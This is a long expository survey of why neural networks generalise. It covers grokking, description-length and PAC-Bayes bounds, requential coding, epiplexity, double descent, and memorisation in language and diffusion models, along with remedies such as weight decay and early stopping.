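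The relation between the crossing and the onset also held in several other settings, including addition and multiplication, but the gap between them varied, so each setting needs its own calibration. In many cases Song and Ye could not determine one of the two sizes, so they could not make the comparison. Only 2 of 25 cases were usable when they varied the depth, and only 5 of 15 when they varied the scale of the initial weights. All the networks were small transformers doing modular arithmetic. The generalisation time may also include some memorisation, since a network training on division can memorise and generalise at once, and nobody has yet measured how long learning the rule takes on its own.

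Song and Ye do not have a full explanation for either law. Kim's *Grokking on the Weight-Decay Clock* (2026) derives, for linear models, a delay inversely proportional to the learning rate times the weight decay, and finds the same scaling in modular addition. In Song and Ye's transformers, the generalisation time was inversely proportional to only about the square root of the weight decay. They suspect normalisation layers are responsible, but have not removed them to test this.

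The share of examples used for training strongly affects the outcome. The earlier paper *Unified View of Grokking, Double Descent and Emergent Abilities* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) divided networks by whether the training set fits within their capacity and whether it exceeds the critical size of Varma and colleagues. If the set fits, the network memorises it first, and if the set also exceeds the critical size, the network later groks. This scheme omits networks that have enough capacity to memorise but generalise at once. However, Huang and colleagues trained on only 2,000 to 4,000 sums modulo 113, at most 31% of the total, and memorising so few examples is quick. Song and Ye used half the pairs. When they reduced the share at the prime 197, networks again grokked consistently, starting at about 760,000 parameters with 40% of the pairs and at about 107,000 with 25%.

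## How much of its capacity a network uses on structured data

A transformer that has room for a whole division table but learns the rule leaves part of its capacity unused. How large that part is depends on what one counts, and researchers have counted three different things:

- parameters that nobody can remove without making the network worse
- bits needed to specify the trained function, which is its description length
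- bits stored about particular training examples, which is memorisation

These counts can differ greatly. Suppose someone trains a network with a billion 16-bit weights on ten colour images, each 32 pixels square. The weights start out random and training adjusts nearly all of them, so they do not end up mostly zero or in any simple pattern. Yet a small file containing the training program, the random seed and the ten labelled images specifies them exactly, because rerunning the program produces the same network. The file takes up about 31 kilobytes plus the code, while the weights take up 2 gigabytes. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, use a similar example to argue that methods that compress the finished weights do not account for how little information training may have put into them.

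Description length also differs from memorisation. A language model that has learned grammar, vocabulary and common facts needs a long description, even if it stores almost nothing about any single document. When the labels are random, memorisation makes up nearly the whole description.

### The description-length bound

Of the three counts, description length has the most direct connection to generalisation. Fix a code for functions before looking at the data, and make sure that no codeword is the beginning of another. The sum of 2^(−L) over all codewords, where L is a codeword's length in bits, is then at most 1. So one can treat 2^(−L) as the probability P(h) in the bound that weights functions unequally. With probability at least 1 − δ,

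gap ≤ Δ·√((L ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / 2n),

where n is the number of independent training examples and Δ is the range of the loss. For a loss between 0 and 1, a million examples and δ = 0.05, the formula gives:

| Description length L (bits) | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.06 |
| 100,000 | 0.19 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.59 |
| 3,000,000 | 1.02 (no guarantee) |

The guarantee does not depend directly on the number of parameters. A network with a billion parameters gets the same guarantee as one with a thousand if both have 10,000-bit descriptions.

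A network that fits a million random yes/no labels has a gap of about 0.5, and the bound allows a gap that large only if L is at least 720,000 bits. So a code chosen in advance is unlikely to describe such a network in much less space than the labels take up.

Any file format can serve as the code. Wilson notes that an ordinary file of C bits needs about 2 log₂ C extra bits to mark where it ends, or about 27 bits for a 10,000-bit file. The bound still holds if the code is badly chosen, but it is loose.

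PAC-Bayes bounds reduce the complexity term further when many weight settings work equally well. They apply to a network drawn at random from a distribution Q of good solutions, and they replace L with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence KL(Q‖P), which measures how far Q departs from the prior P. Suppose a file stores each weight as one of 65,536 equally likely values, which takes 16 bits, and any of 256 of those values would work equally well. The divergence is then log₂(65,536/256), or 8 bits per weight. The bound leaves out the other 8 bits, which only specify which of the 256 values the weight has.

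### Pruning, low-dimensional training and quantisation

Pruning, the oldest of the common ways to shrink a trained network, goes back to at least 1989. It zeroes the weights that contribute least, and researchers often found that a small fraction of the weights was enough. The description length of a pruned network depends on more than the number of remaining weights, because the file also has to record their positions. If 100,000 out of a million weights remain, encoding their positions takes about 470,000 bits, in addition to the bits needed for their values.

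Li, Farkhoor and colleagues (2018), in *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Objective Landscapes*, restricted the weights before training instead. They started from random weights θ₀ and allowed training to move only within a random subspace:

θ = θ₀ + Pw.

Here P is a fixed random matrix and w is a short list of d trainable numbers. The intrinsic dimension is the value of d at which the network, as d increases, first reaches 90% of the accuracy of an ordinary one. In a toy problem with 1,000 parameters and ten conditions to satisfy, the method correctly gave an intrinsic dimension of ten.

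For a fully connected network with 199,210 weights trained on MNIST, the intrinsic dimension was about 750, so two random seeds and 750 numbers specify the network. Across 20 networks whose sizes differed by a factor of 24, the intrinsic dimension varied by a factor of only 1.33, which means nearly every parameter added to these networks was redundant for this task.

The data had a much larger effect. When Li and colleagues gave 50,000 MNIST images random labels, a fully connected network needed 190,000 dimensions to fit them to the same standard. Li and colleagues also rearranged the pixels of every image in the same random order. The fully connected network still needed 750 dimensions, because its architecture doesn't depend on which pixels are neighbours, but the intrinsic dimension of a small convolutional network rose from 290 to 1,400. Rearranging pixels removes no information, so the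 dimension rose because the data suited the convolutional architecture less well.

These figures are low partly because of the 90% threshold. Matching a well-tuned network exactly could take nearly as many dimensions as there are parameters. The number of dimensions is also a crude measure of information. Fitting the random labels took 3.8 dimensions per label, or 122 bits at 32-bit precision, although a random label from ten classes contains only 3.3 bits.

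*Low Dimensional Landscape Hypothesis is True* (2021) reduced the number of dimensions by a further factor of ten, at almost full accuracy, by choosing the subspace from the path of an earlier training run. A random subspace can be described by its seed alone, but one taken from training depends on the data and must be stored in the file too. Having fewer trainable parameters therefore doesn't necessarily shorten the network's description.

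Quantisation rounds each number to one of a few levels. In *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues combined it with low-dimensional training and learned the levels along with the weights. With 1,000 dimensions and four equally common levels, their code would take 2,106 bits, of which 2,000 encode the numbers and the rest encode the levels and their frequencies. Networks became less compressible when the researchers shuffled pixels or labels to destroy the data's structure.

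Lotfi and colleagues' method guarantees a test error of at most 58.2% on CIFAR-10, compared with 90% for guessing. The much tighter bound of 16.6%, which Wilson cites, comes from the same study but relies on a prior fitted to part of the training data. The study showed that testing the network behind that prior on the rest of the training data gives a bound about as tight. The 16.6% bound is valid, but it is therefore little evidence of how compressible the trained network is.

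Large language models have too many parameters for most of these methods, but quantisation still works. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) rounded the weights of existing models to 4 bits each and obtained the best bounds up to then for compute-optimal models. A compute-optimal model has the balance of parameters and training data that gives the lowest loss for a fixed computing budget, about 20 tokens per parameter. At 4 bits per parameter, the length of the model's description is proportional to both the number of parameters and the amount of data, so the largest term of the bound is the same at every model size.

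They suspected that the information in the model grows more slowly, roughly as the square root of the number of parameters. They estimated this from the loss curve but did not provide an actual code. Even by that estimate, the description would be shorter than 4 bits per parameter only in models with more than about 20 billion parameters.

### Coding a network through its own samples

The ten-image example suggests another kind of code, one that describes how to repeat the training instead of listing the weights. For an ordinary network, the difficulty is that the description has to include the training data. Prequential coding does this compactly. A sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each batch using the current network's predictions, then both train on that batch before moving to the next. The total code length is the area under the loss curve.

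Much of that code length has nothing to do with what the network learns. Nobody can predict the number that follows "My lucky number is", yet the sender must still use bits to encode it. Such details keep adding to the total even after the network has stopped improving.

Qiu and colleagues avoid this overhead with a method they call requential coding, which uses a teacher network and a student network. The two usually have the same architecture, but only the teacher trains on real data.

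1. The sender and receiver start with the same untrained student and agree on a training procedure and a random seed.
2. The student generates a numbered list of candidate batches. The shared seed ensures that both parties get the same list.
3. The sender compares the student's and teacher's probabilities for the candidates and accepts one, by a rule that gives the accepted batch the same distribution as a sample from the teacher.
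4. The sender transmits only the number of that candidate. The receiver regenerates the batch from the number.
5. Both parties train their copies of the student on the batch. The sender trains the teacher further on real data, and the cycle starts again.

At the end, the receiver has the trained student and has needed neither the teacher nor the real data.

A small example shows why the code costs bits only where the two networks disagree. Suppose the student gives the tokens A and B a probability of one half each, while the teacher gives A 90% and B 10%. The sender goes down the student's list, accepts any A, and accepts each B with a probability of one in nine. The accepted token is then A 90% of the time, as it would be if it came from the teacher. When the sender handles many such tokens together, the cost approaches

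0.9 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log₂(0.1/0.5) = 0.53 bits per token.

This is KL(Q‖P), where Q is now the teacher's distribution and P the student's. If the teacher also gave each token a probability of one half, the sender could always accept the first candidate and would need almost no bits. Prequential coding would still use a full bit for every token. Each message adds a small overhead, which is negligible for batches of half a million tokens.

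The teacher's predictions should stay close to the student's, because every difference adds bits to the code, but they must also stay better than the student's, or the student can't learn from them. Qiu and colleagues average the teacher's recent weights to remove noise. Sometimes they also reset the teacher to a copy of the student and train it on real data until its loss returns to the level before the reset. They don't train the student during this step, so it adds nothing to the code. The new teacher predicts as well as the old one, but its predictions are usually closer to the student's.

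The method was tested on transformers with 100 million parameters that learned to predict text or the pixels of greyscale images. It used one to two orders of magnitude fewer bits per token than prequential coding, whose total code length exceeded the size of the uncompressed 32-bit weights. On all three datasets, the new code took up less than 4 bits per parameter.

For compute-optimal language models, the code is about 1 bit per parameter. Networks trained on random strings can store about 3.6 bits per parameter, so on this evidence a compute-optimal model uses at most around 28% of its capacity. Some of that 1 bit may be unnecessary, because the code grows throughout training and still includes information that the student learned early and later lost.

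The code also describes the student, which learns only from the teacher's samples (distillation) and whose loss on real data stays slightly above the teacher's. For a network trained in the ordinary way, the method therefore gives the code length of a close copy, not of the network itself.

The method is currently impractical for sending files, because the number of candidates the sender must examine grows exponentially with the divergence. Qiu and colleagues calculate the code length by sampling directly from the teacher and summing the divergences, which takes about 2.3 times as much computation as ordinary training. This is enough for a generalisation bound, which requires only that the code exists.

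### Shorter codes for larger models

Qiu and colleagues trained models with between 14 million and a billion parameters on web text and found that larger models had shorter codes, meaning they needed fewer bits to reach the same loss. Smaller sets of models trained on characters and on pixels showed the same trend. They also compared single networks of 77 million parameters with groups of two, four and eight such networks whose predictions were averaged. The group of eight took fewer bits in total to reach a given loss than a single network did.

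Larger models learn more from each sample, so they need fewer bits of correction from the teacher. Methods that compress finished weights cannot exploit this, because even at one bit per weight, a larger model takes more bits. But part of the advantage comes from computation, since the receiver has to repeat the student's training to decode the file, and this takes more work for a larger model. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that small models might also get shorter codes if larger models were used to encode the small models' training data.

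The shorter codes lead to tighter bounds. Text is not a set of independent examples, so Qiu and colleagues use the bound that Finzi and colleagues had derived for language models in 2025:

true loss ≤ training loss + C ln V + √(2C) + Σ√C.

V is the number of possible tokens, and C is approximately L ln 2 divided by the number of training tokens. Σ measures how much the loss varies from token to token. The loss is in nats, and one nat is 1.44 bits. With 50,257 possible tokens and 20 training tokens per parameter, the terms other than the last are:

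| Code | C | C ln V | √(2C) | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits per parameter | 0.139 | 1.50 | 0.53 | 2.03 |
| 1 bit per parameter | 0.035 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.64 |

The bounds based on requential coding were tighter than bounds based on 4-bit weights, even though Qiu and colleagues assumed that rounding the weights did no harm. The requential-coding bounds also tightened with scale. In compute-optimal models above the smallest sizes, bits per parameter fell as a power law, and the guaranteed gap shrank with it. If the power law continues, the guaranteed gap will eventually vanish, but the largest model tested had only about a billion parameters.

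Finzi and colleagues proved the guarantee only for a slightly smoothed version of the model and for new tokens that follow the contexts in the training text. It does not cover the loss on entirely new documents.

Repeating data reverses the trend. When Qiu and colleagues trained a model repeatedly on the same 100 million tokens, its training loss kept falling, but its code grew so fast that the bound was best after about one pass. The extra bits are a sign of memorisation. Examining only the final weights would not have shown when these bits accumulated.

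### Learnable structure in random strings, images and text

If the code leaves out unpredictable detail, its length should depend on how much structure the data contain. Qiu and colleagues trained models on a single pass through five billion tokens of several kinds of data. Random strings and endlessly repeated strings produced very short codes, images produced much longer ones, and text produced the longest. Prequential coding gave similar, very large totals for random strings, images and text.

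Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, give this quantity a formal definition. Consider all programs that can assign probabilities to a dataset within a time limit T. Choose the program P that minimises

length of P + average number of bits needed to encode the data using P.

The length of the chosen program is the data's epiplexity, which measures structure. The second term is the time-bounded entropy, which measures what still looks random. Some examples for strings of a million bits:

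| Data | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Random bits | Very low | About a million bits |
| 01 repeated, or 10 repeated | Very low | Almost none |
| Output of a secure pseudorandom generator | Very low | Nearly a million bits |

The last row shows why the time limit matters. The generator stretches a short seed into a long string, so with unlimited time a program could recover the seed and encode the string in very few bits. If the generator is secure, neither an efficient program nor a network can do this or distinguish the string from random noise.

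Simple rules can produce data with a lot of structure. In one experiment, networks had to predict a row of 64 cells after 48 updates. Each cell is 0 or 1, and a rule determines its next value from its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 such rules, so each takes eight bits to specify. With rule 15, training quickly reached the best possible loss. With rule 30, the network learned nothing. With rule 54, the loss kept falling slowly, and the network acquired much more structure than with the other two rules.

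A network that learns rule 54 can end up with a far longer description than the rule itself, because it lacks the computation to apply the rule step by step and has to learn shortcuts, such as how recurring shapes move and collide. Finzi and colleagues also trained a network that worked through the intermediate steps. Above a certain amount of compute, it did better than the network that predicted the outcome directly, and its estimated description length suddenly dropped, probably because it had learned to simulate the rule.

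In a comparison of three kinds of natural data under the same computing budget, web text had the highest epiplexity and small images the lowest, with chess games in between. The images contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, mostly the exact values of pixels.

This ranking depends on how the data are encoded and ordered. When an encoder first summarised each image patch as a single token, the estimated epiplexity of images rose considerably. Chess models that received the final board before the moves learned more structure than models that received the moves first. They were later better at judging positions but not at solving chess puzzles. Finzi and colleagues warn that high epiplexity does not guarantee that what a network learns will be useful for a given task.

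How much structure a language model learns also depends on how often each pattern occurs. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers what the best possible compressor of a given size would store. It would start with syntax, which saves bits in every sentence, then add common facts and later rarer ones. It would store noise only if it had space left over. The researchers tested this with invented biographies in which some people appeared far more often than others. Small models learned only the most frequent facts, even after sufficient training. Each model failed to learn facts that occurred below a threshold frequency, and this threshold was lower for larger models.

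### Data geometry and the fitting of noise

Where the inputs lie in space also affects how much of its capacity a network uses to fit noise. *Generalization Below the Edge of Stability* (Liang, Cloninger and colleagues, 2026) studies this effect in two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient descent with large steps. On a parabola with curvature λ, a step with learning rate η multiplies the distance from the minimum by 1 − ηλ. If λ is greater than 2/η, the distance grows, so gradient descent cannot settle at that minimum. Large steps therefore rule out solutions where the loss curves too sharply.

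Whether this prevents memorisation depends on the data. Each hidden unit is active on one side of a flat boundary, and the network's function bends along that boundary. The limit on curvature keeps the unit's weights small if the boundary runs through the middle of the data, but it barely restricts them if the boundary cuts off only a few examples, so the network can use the unit to fit those examples individually. Liang and colleagues call data "shatterable" if such boundaries can easily divide it into many small groups.

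Points on the surface of a sphere are the extreme case, because a flat cut can separate any one of them from the rest. Liang and colleagues proved that a network with at most n hidden units can fit any labels on n distinct points of a unit sphere while the curvature of the loss stays low. If no label exceeds 1 in absolute value, the curvature for 1,000 points is at most 1.003. Gradient descent could therefore remain at this solution with any learning rate up to about 1.99, so large steps do not prevent memorisation in this case.

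Data that lie on a few lines are much harder to divide. A flat boundary meets a line at a single point, so one unit can separate the two ends but cannot isolate an example in the middle. For data spread over a mixture of m-dimensional balls, Liang and colleagues proved that the generalisation gap is at most of order n^(−1/(2m+4)), up to logarithmic factors. The exponent depends on m, not on the dimension of the surrounding space. For lines (m = 1), halving this bound takes 64 times as much data. In experiments with 20 lines, error fell at nearly the same rate whether the surrounding space had 10 dimensions or 500.

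They then trained networks in the same way on two sets of 50-dimensional inputs, adding noise of variance 1 to the labels. They measured each network's error on the training inputs against the labels without noise. The mean squared error was 1.02 for points from a sphere, so that network had learned essentially all the noise, and 0.07 for points from 20 lines. Most hidden units in the network trained on the sphere were active on less than 10% of the examples, while many in the network trained on the lines were active on 10 to 40%.

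MNIST digits seem to lie close enough to lines or planes for the effect to appear, although real images do not lie on them exactly. With 30,000 examples and the same rule for generating labels, a network soon fitted the noise when the inputs were random Gaussian vectors, but resisted overfitting for tens of thousands of steps when they were MNIST images. The theory covers only two-layer networks. Liang and colleagues leave open how it applies to deep networks, in which each layer changes the geometry of the data that the next one receives.

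## Whether larger networks generalise worse

A larger network can generalise worse than a smaller one by having a higher error on new data or a wider generalisation gap, which is the difference between that error and its training error. The gap can widen even as predictions improve, if extra parameters reduce training error more than they reduce error on new data. The dispute about size is mostly about error on new data.

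The classical expectation comes from separating bias and variance in a model's error on new data. When the same kind of model is trained on many samples of the same size, the bias is the distance between the average prediction and the truth, and the variance is how much the individual predictions scatter around their average. Small models have high bias and very flexible ones have high variance, so as models grow, error on new data should fall to a minimum and then rise in a U-shaped curve.

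### An early exception

Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro found networks that did not follow this curve (*In Search of the Real Inductive Bias*, 2014). They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer on 50,000 MNIST images, shrunk to 100 pixels, without explicit regularisation. A network with 32 hidden units (3,520 weights) already got every training image right, but test error kept falling as they added more units. The same happened on CIFAR-10.

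Neyshabur and colleagues tested whether larger networks did better only because they could better represent the true rule. They trained a network with only four hidden units on all the MNIST images and replaced every label with that network's prediction, so four units were enough to represent the rule exactly. They then trained networks of many sizes on 2,000 of the relabelled images. Test error still fell as the networks grew beyond the size at which training error reached zero, even with 5% of the labels changed at random.

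They suggested that training implicitly favours small weights, and that the size of the weights limits the network more than their number does. They also proved that, for networks with one hidden layer and one output trained with explicit weight decay, adding hidden units cannot lower the minimum of the penalised loss once the units outnumber the training examples. With this penalty, the best solution of a very wide network is no more complex than that of a moderately wide one.

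### Double descent

In *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off*, Belkin, Hsu and colleagues (2018) proposed a single curve that includes both the U shape and the exception. As a model grows, test error falls, rises to a peak near the interpolation threshold, the size at which the model can only just fit the training data exactly, and then falls again. They called this double descent. Wilson traces descriptions of the same behaviour back to at least 1989.

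Their clearest example is a two-layer model whose first layer is random and fixed, so training sets only the output weights. They fitted it to 10,000 MNIST images. With fewer than 10,000 hidden units, test error followed the U-shaped curve. At 10,000 units, one per training image, the model fitted the training data but was useless on new images. With still more units, test error fell below the lowest point of the U.

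Past the threshold, many sets of output weights fit the data exactly, and Belkin and colleagues always chose the one with the smallest Euclidean norm. That norm was largest at the threshold and shrank as they added units. In a smaller demonstration, they fitted ten points with 40 random ReLU units and then with 4,000. The curve from 4,000 units was visibly smoother, and its norm, adjusted for the number of units, was 159, compared with 695 for the curve from 40 units. A larger model can represent more functions that fit the data, and some of the additional ones are smoother, but this helps only if the learning method favours them.

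They saw a similar curve when they trained all the weights of a fully connected network on 4,000 MNIST images. The threshold was at about 40,000 parameters (50 hidden units), or one parameter for each of the ten outputs on each image. Neyshabur and colleagues needed far fewer parameters to fit far more images, presumably because their networks only had to rank the right class first, whereas squared loss requires all ten outputs to match their targets.

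A year later, *Deep Double Descent* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) reported the same pattern in residual networks, other convolutional networks and transformers. One experiment trained 18-layer ResNets of different widths on CIFAR-10 with 15% of the labels randomised. Test error peaked at about the width where the networks could first fit their training labels.

To predict where the peak falls, they defined the effective model complexity of a training procedure as the largest number of examples that it can fit with almost no training error. Unlike VC dimension, this number depends on the labels and on how long training lasts. They conjectured that a larger network can do worse when its effective complexity is close to the number of training examples, and that well below or well above that point, more complexity helps. They could not say how wide the dangerous interval is. But the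 conjecture accounts for several things they observed:

- Longer training raises effective complexity, so a single large network can pass through the peak during training. Its test error falls, rises and falls again.
- Noisy labels and altered copies of the images make the data harder to fit, and both move the peak to larger networks.
- More training examples also move the peak to larger networks, so a network of fixed size can get worse with more data. Some translation models did worse with 18,000 examples than with 4,000.

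Label noise mainly affects the height of the peak. When Nakkiran and colleagues trained the ResNets on CIFAR-10 with correct labels, they saw only a plateau, which grew into a peak as they added wrong labels. On CIFAR-100, a peak appeared even without added noise. They think the underlying cause is a mismatch between the data and what the model can easily express, and that wrong labels are one way to create it. In modular addition, Huang and colleagues saw double descent mainly when training data were scarce. The peak that Morris and colleagues observed when a text dataset began to exceed a language model's capacity is probably a related effect.

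### The peak in linear regression

Belkin, Hsu and Xu (2019), in *Two models of double descent for weak features*, calculated the whole curve for linear regression with p features and n training examples. The features are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and each label is a sum of the features, weighted by a vector β, plus noise of variance σ². When several solutions fit the training data exactly, the learner takes the one with the smallest norm, as gradient descent from zero does.

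No predictor can avoid the noise in the new label itself, which contributes σ². The noise in the training labels adds

σ²p/(n − p − 1) if p is at most n − 2,

σ²n/(p − n − 1) if p is at least n + 2,

and the expected error is infinite in between. Above the threshold, there is also a bias term, ‖β‖²(1 − n/p), which would remain even if the labels had no noise. It arises because n examples reveal β only along n of the p directions. On average, those directions contain a share n/p of its squared length, and the minimum-norm solution puts zero in all the others.

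Suppose that n = 100, that σ² and ‖β‖² are both 1, and that only the first ten features affect the label.

| Features p | Error from label noise | Bias term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0 | 1.02 |
| 98 | 98 | 0 | 98 |
| 102 | 100 | 0.02 | 100 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.50 | 1.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.11 | 0.90 | 1.01 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Close to the threshold, some combination of features hardly varies among the training examples. Suppose its typical value is 0.01 and the learner must use it to fit noise of 0.5. The combination then gets a weight of 50, so the prediction for a new example where its value is 1 is off by 50. With many more features than examples, the learner can fit the same noise using many small weights.

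The noise term is as small with 1,000 features as with ten, but the total error is nine times as large. With 10,000 features, the total error is 1.00, the same as for a model that always predicts zero. The second descent does occur here, but the resulting model is still poor, so falling variance is not enough to make a larger model better.

The outcome changes if the extra features carry information. Belkin and colleagues plotted a case with 40 training examples, 100 possible features and a noise variance of 0.04, in which each model uses a random selection of the features. Their formula gives an expected squared error of 1.04 with no features, 25.7 with 38 and 0.67 with all 100, so the largest model is best. But if someone knows which features matter most and adds them in that order, with the jth feature's true squared weight proportional to 1/j², the formula gives its lowest error, 0.12,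 with 14 features. The largest model is best when the useful information is spread thinly over many features and nobody knows which to choose.

### The second descent in neural networks

Similarly, in the kernel regime, where training barely changes the features, extra width neither raises nor lowers test error much once a network is wide enough to fit any labels. In *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, Montanari and Zhong (2022) studied two-layer networks with d inputs and N hidden units, training only the Nd first-layer weights. They proved that once Nd exceeds the number of examples by a logarithmic factor, the network can fit any labels and its test error is close to that of an infinitely wide network.

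Such a network fits the noise exactly, but on most new inputs its predictions are close to those of a much simpler model with a penalty on its weights. If n is well below d² and the units are ReLUs, the simpler model is linear regression with a ridge penalty of strength 1 on the squared weights. This penalty arises without anyone adding it, from the parts of the activation function that are too complicated to learn from so few examples. Width also can't replace data in this setting. With n between d² and d³, the network learns only the linear and quadratic parts of the true rule, however wide it is.

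In trained networks, the number of parameters is a poor guide to the complexity of the function that training selects. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) estimates how many parameters CIFAR-10 networks effectively use. Past the interpolation threshold, this estimate kept rising with network size for training inputs but fell for test inputs. Wilson describes a comparable result for ResNets on CIFAR-100, where wider networks past the threshold had fewer directions in weight space along which the loss rises steeply. Qiu and colleagues found shorter codes for larger language models, which is consistent with this. On this view, double descent looks strange partly because error is plotted against parameter count, a choice that *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) also questions.

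### Size and prediction in language models

The interpolation threshold matters less for large language models, because most of them train on far more text than they can store. The best evidence on how size affects their generalisation comes from testing them on text published after their training.

Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected new fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code in July 2026 and measured how well 80 language models predicted them. Their score is the size of the text when encoded with the model's predictions, as a percentage of the original file size. For a model with P billion parameters, the best fit was

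compressed size ≈ 3.200 × P^(−0.290) + 5.328.

The curve, which accounts for 91.5% of the variation between models, gives 8.5% for a model with one billion parameters, 7.0% for ten billion and 6.5% for 30 billion. The gains shrink as models grow, but there is no sign that prediction gets worse beyond a certain size.

The fit can't show how much of this improvement is due to size, because it doesn't account for training data, and larger models may have trained on more or better text. Data clearly matter, since some small models beat much larger ones. Qwen3.5-9B averages 6.59% over the 14 kinds of text (lower is better), compared with 6.79% for OLMo-3-32B, which has more than three times as many parameters. OLMo-3-32B does better on news, with 8.05% against 8.60%. It does worse mostly on code and non-English articles, which suggests that the two models' training data differed.

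Models from the same developer and generation probably have more similar training data, so comparing them removes some of this confounding:

| Family | Parameters (billions) | Average compressed size (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 0.8, 1.9, 4.2, 9.0 | 8.62, 7.75, 6.98, 6.59 |
| RWKV7-G1J | 1.5, 2.9, 7.2, 13.3 | 7.64, 7.12, 6.71, 6.31 |
| Gemma 3 | 4.3, 12.2, 27.4 | 7.22, 6.57, 6.30 |
| OLMo 3 | 7.3, 32.2 | 7.54, 6.79 |

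In each family, the larger model predicts new text better. Developers can vary the amount of training text or the training method within a family, so this is not a controlled experiment. Some of the test text may also have been in the training data, because copies can circulate before the official publication date.

### Verbatim memorisation

A larger model can memorise more passages word for word, but the space they take up should do little to worsen its predictions on new text. As a rough calculation, if a model would otherwise need three bits per token, storing a 50-token passage takes about 150 bits, and storing a million such passages takes 150 million. At 3.6 bits per parameter, that is the capacity of about 42 million parameters, or half a percent of a model with 8 billion.

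Memorising a passage also interferes little with predicting other text, because it changes the model's predictions mainly after the passage's own opening words, which most new text doesn't contain. So a model can memorise more passages while still improving on other text. Suppose a small model needs 3.0 bits per token for its training text and 3.1 for new text, while a larger one needs 2.5 and 2.8. The gap between training and new text is three times as large for the larger model, but it predicts both better.

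Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) point out in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models* that a model can reproduce some passages from general patterns, without memorising them. A larger model that knows more of these patterns will reproduce more text even if it has not memorised more.

### A million steps on the same strings

Memorisation does harm prediction when new examples share their contexts with the memorised ones. Wang and colleagues created an artificial language of this kind, with 60 words in six categories of ten. Every sentence has one word from each of the categories A to E, in that order, and a word from the sixth category at the beginning or the end. The five ordered words can form 100,000 sequences. The researchers used 50,000 in training, each in 20 sentences, and held out others for testing.

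A model that has learned the grammar perfectly but memorised none of the training sentences needs 20.9 bits per sentence. Wang and colleagues trained three transformers, with one, two and four layers and internal widths of 8, 32 and 64. Early in training, all three approached 20.9 bits on both training and held-out sentences. Training continued to a million steps, or 128 passes over the data.

The smallest network stayed close to the ideal. The middle one began to favour the training sentences, and its code for held-out sentences grew longer. The largest favoured the training sentences much more strongly, and by the end it gave nearly every training sentence in the sample a higher probability than a typical held-out sentence. Repeating the experiment with other random seeds gave the same main results.

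The sizes of the networks may explain this. Recording which 50,000 of the 100,000 sequences occur in training takes about 100,000 bits. The networks have roughly 2,000, 28,000 and 200,000 parameters, so at 3.6 bits per parameter they could store about 7,000, 100,000 and 720,000 bits. Only the largest has much more capacity than it would need to memorise which sequences occur in training.

Memorising the training list also reduces the training loss only slightly, while making the held-out sentences less probable. A network that memorised the whole list could save only one bit per training sentence, because the list halves the number of possibilities. After any four words from A to D, on average five of the ten possible fifth words occur in training. Any probability the network moves to those five comes from the other five, which are the words that complete the held-out sentences. In ordinary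 text, it is rare for every partial context of a new sentence to also occur in a memorised one, so the result doesn't show that large language models trained on varied text lose generalisation in the same way.

### Memorisation in image generators

The problem is more practical in diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. During training, the developer adds random noise to an image, and the network learns to predict the noise. Each pass over the data uses fresh noise, so m passes produce m noisy copies of every image. The best possible predictor for the training images pulls each noisy copy back towards its original, so it reproduces the training set when used to generate images.

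Urfin, Bonnaire and colleagues (2026), in *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models*, analysed how this affects larger networks. In a simplified model with p hidden units and n training images, the test loss starts to rise when p reaches about n, peaks when p is about nm, and then falls, but not back to its earlier minimum. Past the peak, the variance falls but the bias keeps rising. Useless features also lowered variance and raised bias in linear regression, but for a different reason. Here the bias rises because a network that minimises the training objective more fully moves further from the true distribution.

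The curve had the same general shape for image networks with 29,000 to 240 million parameters, trained on small greyscale pictures of faces. In practice m can be around 2,000, which puts the peak at very large network sizes. Developers who train without any restraint would therefore see only the rising part of the curve, where larger networks do worse.

### What removes the harm

A penalty on large weights acts directly on the cause of the peak in regression. In the example with a weight of 50, the learner minimises the squared error plus λ times the squared weight, which gives a weight of 0.5 × 0.01/(0.01² + λ). With λ = 0.01, the weight drops from 50 to about 0.5. Belkin and colleagues cite a proof that the peak disappears in linear regression when the penalty is set to its best strength. The strength matters, because Nakkiran and colleagues still saw a peak in convolutional networks they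 trained on noisy labels with weight decay.

Early stopping also removes the peak in most cases, because a network that stops training before it fits the noise never reaches the threshold. OpenAI's *Deep double descent*, which summarises the same experiments, describes the peak as a feature of training without early stopping or regularisation. Nakkiran and colleagues found one exception, ResNets trained on CIFAR-100 with correct labels, where a peak remained even when they stopped training each network when its test error was lowest.

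Early stopping and regularisation reverse the effect of size in diffusion models. When Urfin and colleagues stopped each image network at its lowest test loss, that loss fell steadily as the networks grew. A well-tuned penalty did the same in their simplified model. More passes over the data then helped too, although they had made models worse without these remedies. One measure of image quality, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, still had a peak. Urfin and colleagues suspect this is because they chose when to stop training by the loss rather than by that measure.

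Stopping early would have been enough in the artificial language, because all three transformers were near the ideal early in training. Wang and colleagues used neither weight decay nor dropout, so it is unknown whether those would have protected the larger networks through a million steps.

More data helps less dependably near the fitting threshold, because it can move the peak in test error onto the network in use. Nakkiran and colleagues saw no case of this when they stopped training at the best time. In diffusion models, according to earlier work that Urfin and colleagues cite, the training time before memorisation sets in grows in proportion to the number of images, while the time needed to learn the general distribution does not. A larger dataset therefore leaves more time between the two in which to stop training.

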